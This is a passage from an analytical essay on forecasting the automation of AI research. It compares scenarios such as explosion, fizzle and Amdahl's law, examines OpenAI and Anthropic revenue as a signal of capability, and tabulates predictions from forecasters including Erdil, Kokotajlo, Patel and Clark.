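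A government could also target software efficiency directly. In Tadepalli's model, lowering the return on efficiency research by about 6% from the central estimate would stop progress from sustaining itself. But the true return is so uncertain that nobody would know whether 6% was enough.

### What would separate the experts' views

Participants at the workshop often talked past each other because they pictured automation unfolding in different ways. Toner and colleagues describe four of these ways, and the last column of the table gives evidence that would favour each.

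| Picture | What happens | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | AI takes over ever more research, and faster progress removes each bottleneck in turn | Progress keeps speeding up without faster growth in staff or chips |
| Fizzle | AI takes over ever more research, but improvements get too hard to find | AI does nearly all the research, and yearly gains shrink |
| Amdahl's law | Some tasks resist automation and limit the whole process | More agents stop helping, and people stay busy with the same few tasks |
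| Expanding pie | Progress keeps creating new tasks that only people can do | Progress is fast, and companies keep hiring for new kinds of work |

Today's evidence fits all of these scenarios. Agents write most of Anthropic's code while people still set the priorities, as one would expect either early in an explosion or just before progress stalls. The scenarios differ mainly in what happens to the tasks people still do, so those tasks are worth tracking. If a company listed the tasks that most delayed its researchers each quarter, items would keep dropping off the list in an explosion, while under Amdahl's law the same few would stay at the top.

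Toner and colleagues suggest other signs that companies could report, such as how often people have to step in and the share of improvements for which an AI would deserve first authorship. Spending and hiring would also be informative. For example, a company that stopped hiring junior engineers but kept recruiting senior scientists would probably expect AI to take over engineering well before it could choose research directions.

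They also propose tracking AI's progress through a sequence of research tasks, from engineering to running experiments, then proposing ideas and finally setting strategy. If AI took two years to master the first task and one year to master the second, that would be some reason to expect it to master the third soon. But the workshop's organisers knew of no benchmarks for the last two tasks. *TasteVal* has since tested part of the third by having models design experiments for problems that people had already chosen. Good evidence about strategy may not appear until shortly before AI can do all of the research, which would leave little time to act on it.

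## What today's revenue says about future capability

Outsiders can see AI companies' revenue but not their internal research, and some treat revenue as a leading indicator of future AI capabilities. Writing for Epoch AI, You and Bye make this case. They point out that customers pay almost $10 billion a month for Claude and GPT models, which is evidence of the models' usefulness beyond benchmark scores.

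Growth normally slows as a company gets bigger, because its product matures and the most likely customers have already bought. But the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew faster in 2026 than in 2025, at least until August. If it tripled every year, it would grow roughly a thousandfold in six years, from about a thousandth of the world economy to all of it. You and Bye do this calculation "very naively", in their words, to show that within six years either the growth will slow or AI will have transformed the economy. They don't offer it as a forecast.

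Revenue projections depend heavily on which months one extrapolates from. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin extrapolated from Anthropic's growth in the first half of the year, an 85-fold annual rate, and calculated that its revenue would match world GDP by early 2028, though he didn't believe that projection.

The projection changes even more if growth slows. Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, agreed that revenue is probably the most reliable trend to extrapolate, but expected the AI industry's growth rate to fall by about 30% each time its revenue doubled. His precedent was internet companies, whose revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, reached $800 billion in 2000, and has doubled at most twice since then, after adjusting for inflation. His threshold was $20 trillion a year, roughly what the world pays people for work they could do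 from home.

This table starts from the two companies' combined $131 billion at the end of October 2026 and assumes a world economy of $120 trillion.

| Growth from now on | Years to $20 trillion | Years to $120 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 85-fold a year | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Threefold a year | 4.6 | 6.2 |
| 25% a quarter, as in autumn 2026 | 5.6 | 7.6 |
| Threefold a year at first, then slowing by Erdil's rule | 18 | 48 |

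Revenue in 2027 will hardly help to choose between the last row and steady tripling. By the end of that year, the two companies would earn about $470 billion a year if revenue kept tripling and $400 billion if it followed Erdil's rule. Different ways of accounting for cloud sales could produce a gap that size. By the end of 2029, the figures would be $4.2 trillion and $1.2 trillion, a large enough gap to tell the two apart.

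### Progress or diffusion

You and Bye think the meaning of revenue growth depends on whether it comes from model improvements, which can keep raising revenue for as long as they continue, or from adoption by more users, which tends to slow after a few years.

A burst of revenue growth can fade, as it did after ChatGPT. GPT-3 earned OpenAI at most tens of millions of dollars a year. ChatGPT and GPT-4 raised the company's revenue to an annual rate of $1 billion in 2023, more than a tenfold increase, but growth slowed to threefold in 2024. Revenue growth from the coding agents behind the 2026 surge could slow in the same way, unless models soon cross another threshold, such as handling large projects or office work outside coding.

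| Where to look | If new capability drives growth | If diffusion drives growth | Evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Revenue jumps after strong releases and flattens between them | Revenue rises smoothly whatever companies release | OpenAI's revenue seems to have jumped in September and then stalled |
| Existing customers | They give AI new kinds of work | More of their staff use AI for the same work | Anthropic's spend about nine times as much as a year ago, which fits both |
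| Older models | They lose their revenue quickly | They keep earning | Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from recent models, partly because customers switch |

The second row would be the most informative if companies published data that separated new uses from wider adoption of existing ones. A law firm that used to buy contract summaries and now also buys first drafts of contracts is paying for a new capability. If it still buys only summaries, but for 500 lawyers instead of 50, the growth comes from diffusion. Both changes appear in Anthropic's accounts as a tenfold increase in revenue from one customer.

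Revenue can also grow because there are more chips to sell time on. Erdil noticed in 2025 that the AI industry earned roughly $10,000 a year for each H100's worth of computing power, and that this figure hadn't risen since ChatGPT came out, even though the models had become much better. If so, revenue was a better measure of the chip supply than of capability.

That seems to have changed. OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue grew 3.5-fold in under eight months of 2026, while the world's computing capacity, at 3.3-fold a year, would have grown about 2.2-fold. Part of the difference comes from the two companies taking a larger share of the chips. But Wiblin also reported in July that the cost of renting an H100 had risen 50% since December, even though much better chips were available, so renters were getting more value out of the same hardware. Rents would rise like this if the models improved,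 but also if many new users started using the old ones.

### What OpenAI's flat autumn adds

TickerTrends (2026), a data company that estimates OpenAI's revenue from outside the company, found that revenue rose 13.4% in the four weeks to September 24, around the release of GPT-6 Astra, and 1.9% in the nearly eight weeks from October 2. At the first rate, revenue would grow about fivefold in a year; at the second, it would grow 14%. TickerTrends puts total revenue above the reported $50 billion, but its estimates show the same stall.

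That pattern looks like growth from new capability, since many firms still use AI lightly and OpenAI had room to sell them its existing products.

But new users choose between AI companies, so adoption may have kept growing across the industry and mostly benefited Anthropic, whose revenue was still growing. OpenAI's revenue could then stall even while its models improved.

OpenAI's models improved that autumn. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) describes an OpenAI system solving the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. Few customers need that, and it had no visible effect on sales.

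### Reading capability off revenue

The most explicit attempt to connect revenue to capability comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) found that the leading AI company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They extend this trend to guess when AI companies will have an "automated coder", an AI so good that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

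Two things that rise over time will fit a line like this whether or not one causes the other. The forecasters also list factors the fit omits, including profit margins and how much computing power a company devotes to customers. They give the fit less weight than their estimates of how much AI speeds up coding.

The fit does poorly over short periods. Anthropic's run rate rose from $65 billion to $81 billion between the end of July and the end of October, which implies a gain of about 1.4 points. The forecasters put the normal pace at 15 points a year, or nearly 4 a quarter. Someone relying on revenue would have concluded that progress had slowed by more than half, while METR judged that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The fit overestimated progress earlier in the year, when growth from $9 billion to $47 billion in five months implied a gain of 11 points instead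 of the 6 expected at the normal pace.

Forecasts based on revenue, coding speedups and time horizons all gave similar dates for the automated coder, which Lifland and colleagues found encouraging. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods, including how much revenue an automated coder would bring in. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but admit they may have been biased without noticing.

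### Rising revenue after progress stops

Suppose a new level of capability arrives each year and opens a market three times as large as the last, worth $10 billion, then $30 billion, then $90 billion. Customers take time to adopt it, so each market reaches 20% of its full size in its first year, 70% in its second and 100% in its third. (All of these numbers are invented.)

| Year | Revenue if new levels keep arriving ($ billion) | Revenue if progress stops after year 3 ($ billion) |
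|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 13 | 13 |
| 3 | 49 | 49 |
| 4 | 157 | 103 |
| 5 | 481 | 130 |
| 6 | 1,453 | 130 |

Revenue more than doubles in the year after progress stops. An observer who expected growth to slow anyway might see nothing wrong until year 5. You and Bye make a similar point about actual revenue. They think that if the two companies' sales pass $300 billion a year by August 2027, AI will eventually become a trillion-dollar industry even if the models never improve again.

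High revenue can't show that capability is still growing. It helps pay for further attempts to improve capability, but those attempts may fail.

### Fast progress with little revenue

GPT-3 also shows that low sales can precede rapid growth. AI looked like a niche product judging by its sales in 2021, but it was a billion-dollar business two years later.

Investors can fund research that customers don't pay for, as OpenAI's did in 2025. Clark's *Automating AI Research* mentions a start-up, Recursive Superintelligence, that raised $500 million to automate AI research. If a company short of chips moves some from customers to researchers, its revenue could fall while its models improve faster.

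But investors do look at revenue. Landymore reports that OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in its latest quarter and was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, after already lowering its target. At that rate of loss, $20 billion would last about four and a half months. Anthropic, whose sales were growing, raised $81 billion when it went public in November. A company with slow sales can therefore keep doing fast research as long as it has cash or willing investors, and a year of flat sales would hurt OpenAI's research much more than a single flat quarter.

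### Why forecasters disagree

The best argument for expecting revenue to come first is Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), in which Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that AI will create most of its value by doing ordinary work. By their estimate, research and development has produced only about a fifth of the growth in US labour productivity since 1988. The economy also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. In addition, a company that makes a discovery keeps only part of the benefit.

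They also thought research would be hard to automate. They judged that only six of the 14 tasks in a medical scientist's job can be done with abstract reasoning alone. On this view, AI that could do the whole job could also do most other jobs, so waves of automation, and the revenue from them, should arrive before AI takes over research. These would give plenty of warning before an explosion in capability.

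Medical scientists are a poor guide to AI researchers, though, because AI researchers handle no tissue samples and do nearly all their work on computers. Erdil and Barnett's stronger argument is that research also needs experiments, which need chips, and that the whole economy has to help produce more chips. They gave no dates, so we can't judge their timing at the end of 2027, but we could find that they got the order wrong if AI were doing all of AI research by then while most office work still needed people.

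In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capability to keep improving quickly, but think the speed at which people and organisations change will determine how fast society does. In their example, AI may well find drugs faster, but clinical trials would still take years unless regulators and companies redesign them.

This argument doesn't imply a revenue forecast. Organisations that are slow to change might be slow to buy AI, but a firm can spend a lot on AI long before it has reorganised around it, so neither $200 billion nor $500 billion in 2027 would refute the argument. Their claim about capability is easier to test. They see a growing gap between what AI can do on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones, and plan to repeat their open-ended tests regularly. If expert reviewers start accepting the agents' papers in 2027, that gap will have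 narrowed.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used to argue from AI's disappointing sales that it wasn't useful enough. According to TBPN Digest's *Dwarkesh Patel on AI acceleration, the missing ChatGPT moment for agents* (2025), he said cost wasn't the obstacle, since models were extremely cheap yet call centres were still fully staffed. Workers earn trillions of dollars, so he reasoned that AI able to work like a person should already have been earning far more.

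Price competition weakens this argument a little. If AI did all $20 trillion of remote work at a tenth of the wage, AI companies would earn $2 trillion. That is still 15 times what OpenAI and Anthropic earn now, so their revenue is good evidence that today's models can't replace most office workers. It is much weaker evidence about what models will be able to do in two years.

Patel changed his forecast in November 2026 but kept that premise. He had thought superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he still calls it "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work, because he says models lack basic abilities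 to learn.

Progress in mathematics changed Patel's mind more than revenue did. In about three years, models went from failing at addition to solving famous open problems, mostly by persistence and by connecting ideas from different fields. Patel thinks these strengths matter even more in AI research, where companies want methods that work and care little about new theory. He also cites Anthropic's report that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The comparison with mathematics is weakest where results take a long time to check. A computer can check a formal proof quickly, but a new training method may need weeks of computing time before anyone knows whether it helps at full scale.

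Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, still doubts that better software alone can produce an explosion. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a debate with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, he put the chance at 10% to 20% over the next three years, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. They disagree mainly about how far AI researchers could get with a fixed supply of chips and real-world data. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. He expects AI in 2027 to be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

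Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks there is at least a 60% chance that AI will be able to build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. Like his company, he thinks most progress comes from routine engineering, which models already do well. He concedes that models can't yet invent radical new ideas, but doubts they need to. In an Anthropic test of speeding up the training of a small model, Claude achieved a 2.9-fold speedup in May 2025 and a 52-fold speedup in April 2026. A person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup. On a harder test, adapting small models to do better on benchmarks, the best agents scored 25% to 28%, while human teams scored 51%.

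| Forecaster | Capability by the end of 2027 | Revenue by the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Barnett (2025) | No dated prediction, but ordinary jobs should go before research | No figure |
| Kapoor and colleagues | Continued fast improvement, with no measure or threshold | No figure |
| Patel | AI may match the best AI researchers, but 2028 would also fit | No figure |
| Erdil (2026) | Any Steam game, laundry at human speed, and probably no explosion | About $400 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic, if his 2025 rule applies |
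| Kokotajlo | Fully automated AI research, slightly more likely than not | $530–780 billion for Anthropic alone, if it grows at the 5–7-fold yearly rate his group assumed in August |
| Clark | Perhaps a small model that trains its successor | No figure |

The two revenue forecasts in the table apply the forecasters' published growth rates to October's figures. They differ enough to be worth checking, although Kokotajlo's group expected growth to slow, so a lower number could still be consistent with its view.

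FutureSearch, which publishes probabilities for future events, gives a 31% chance that Google DeepMind will report by the end of 2027 that it has crossed one of its own thresholds for AI-driven research.

People who expected fast AI progress have recently been closer to right. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months and found that the public, expert forecasters and AI researchers had all expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders expected slightly faster progress than occurred, and what they predicted for six months ahead generally took six to 18 months. Optimistic revenue forecasts have lately done less well. In July Wiblin said OpenAI and Anthropic were on track for more than $200 billion a year by the end of 2026, but to reach that from October's level, their revenue would have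 needed to grow by over 50% in two months.
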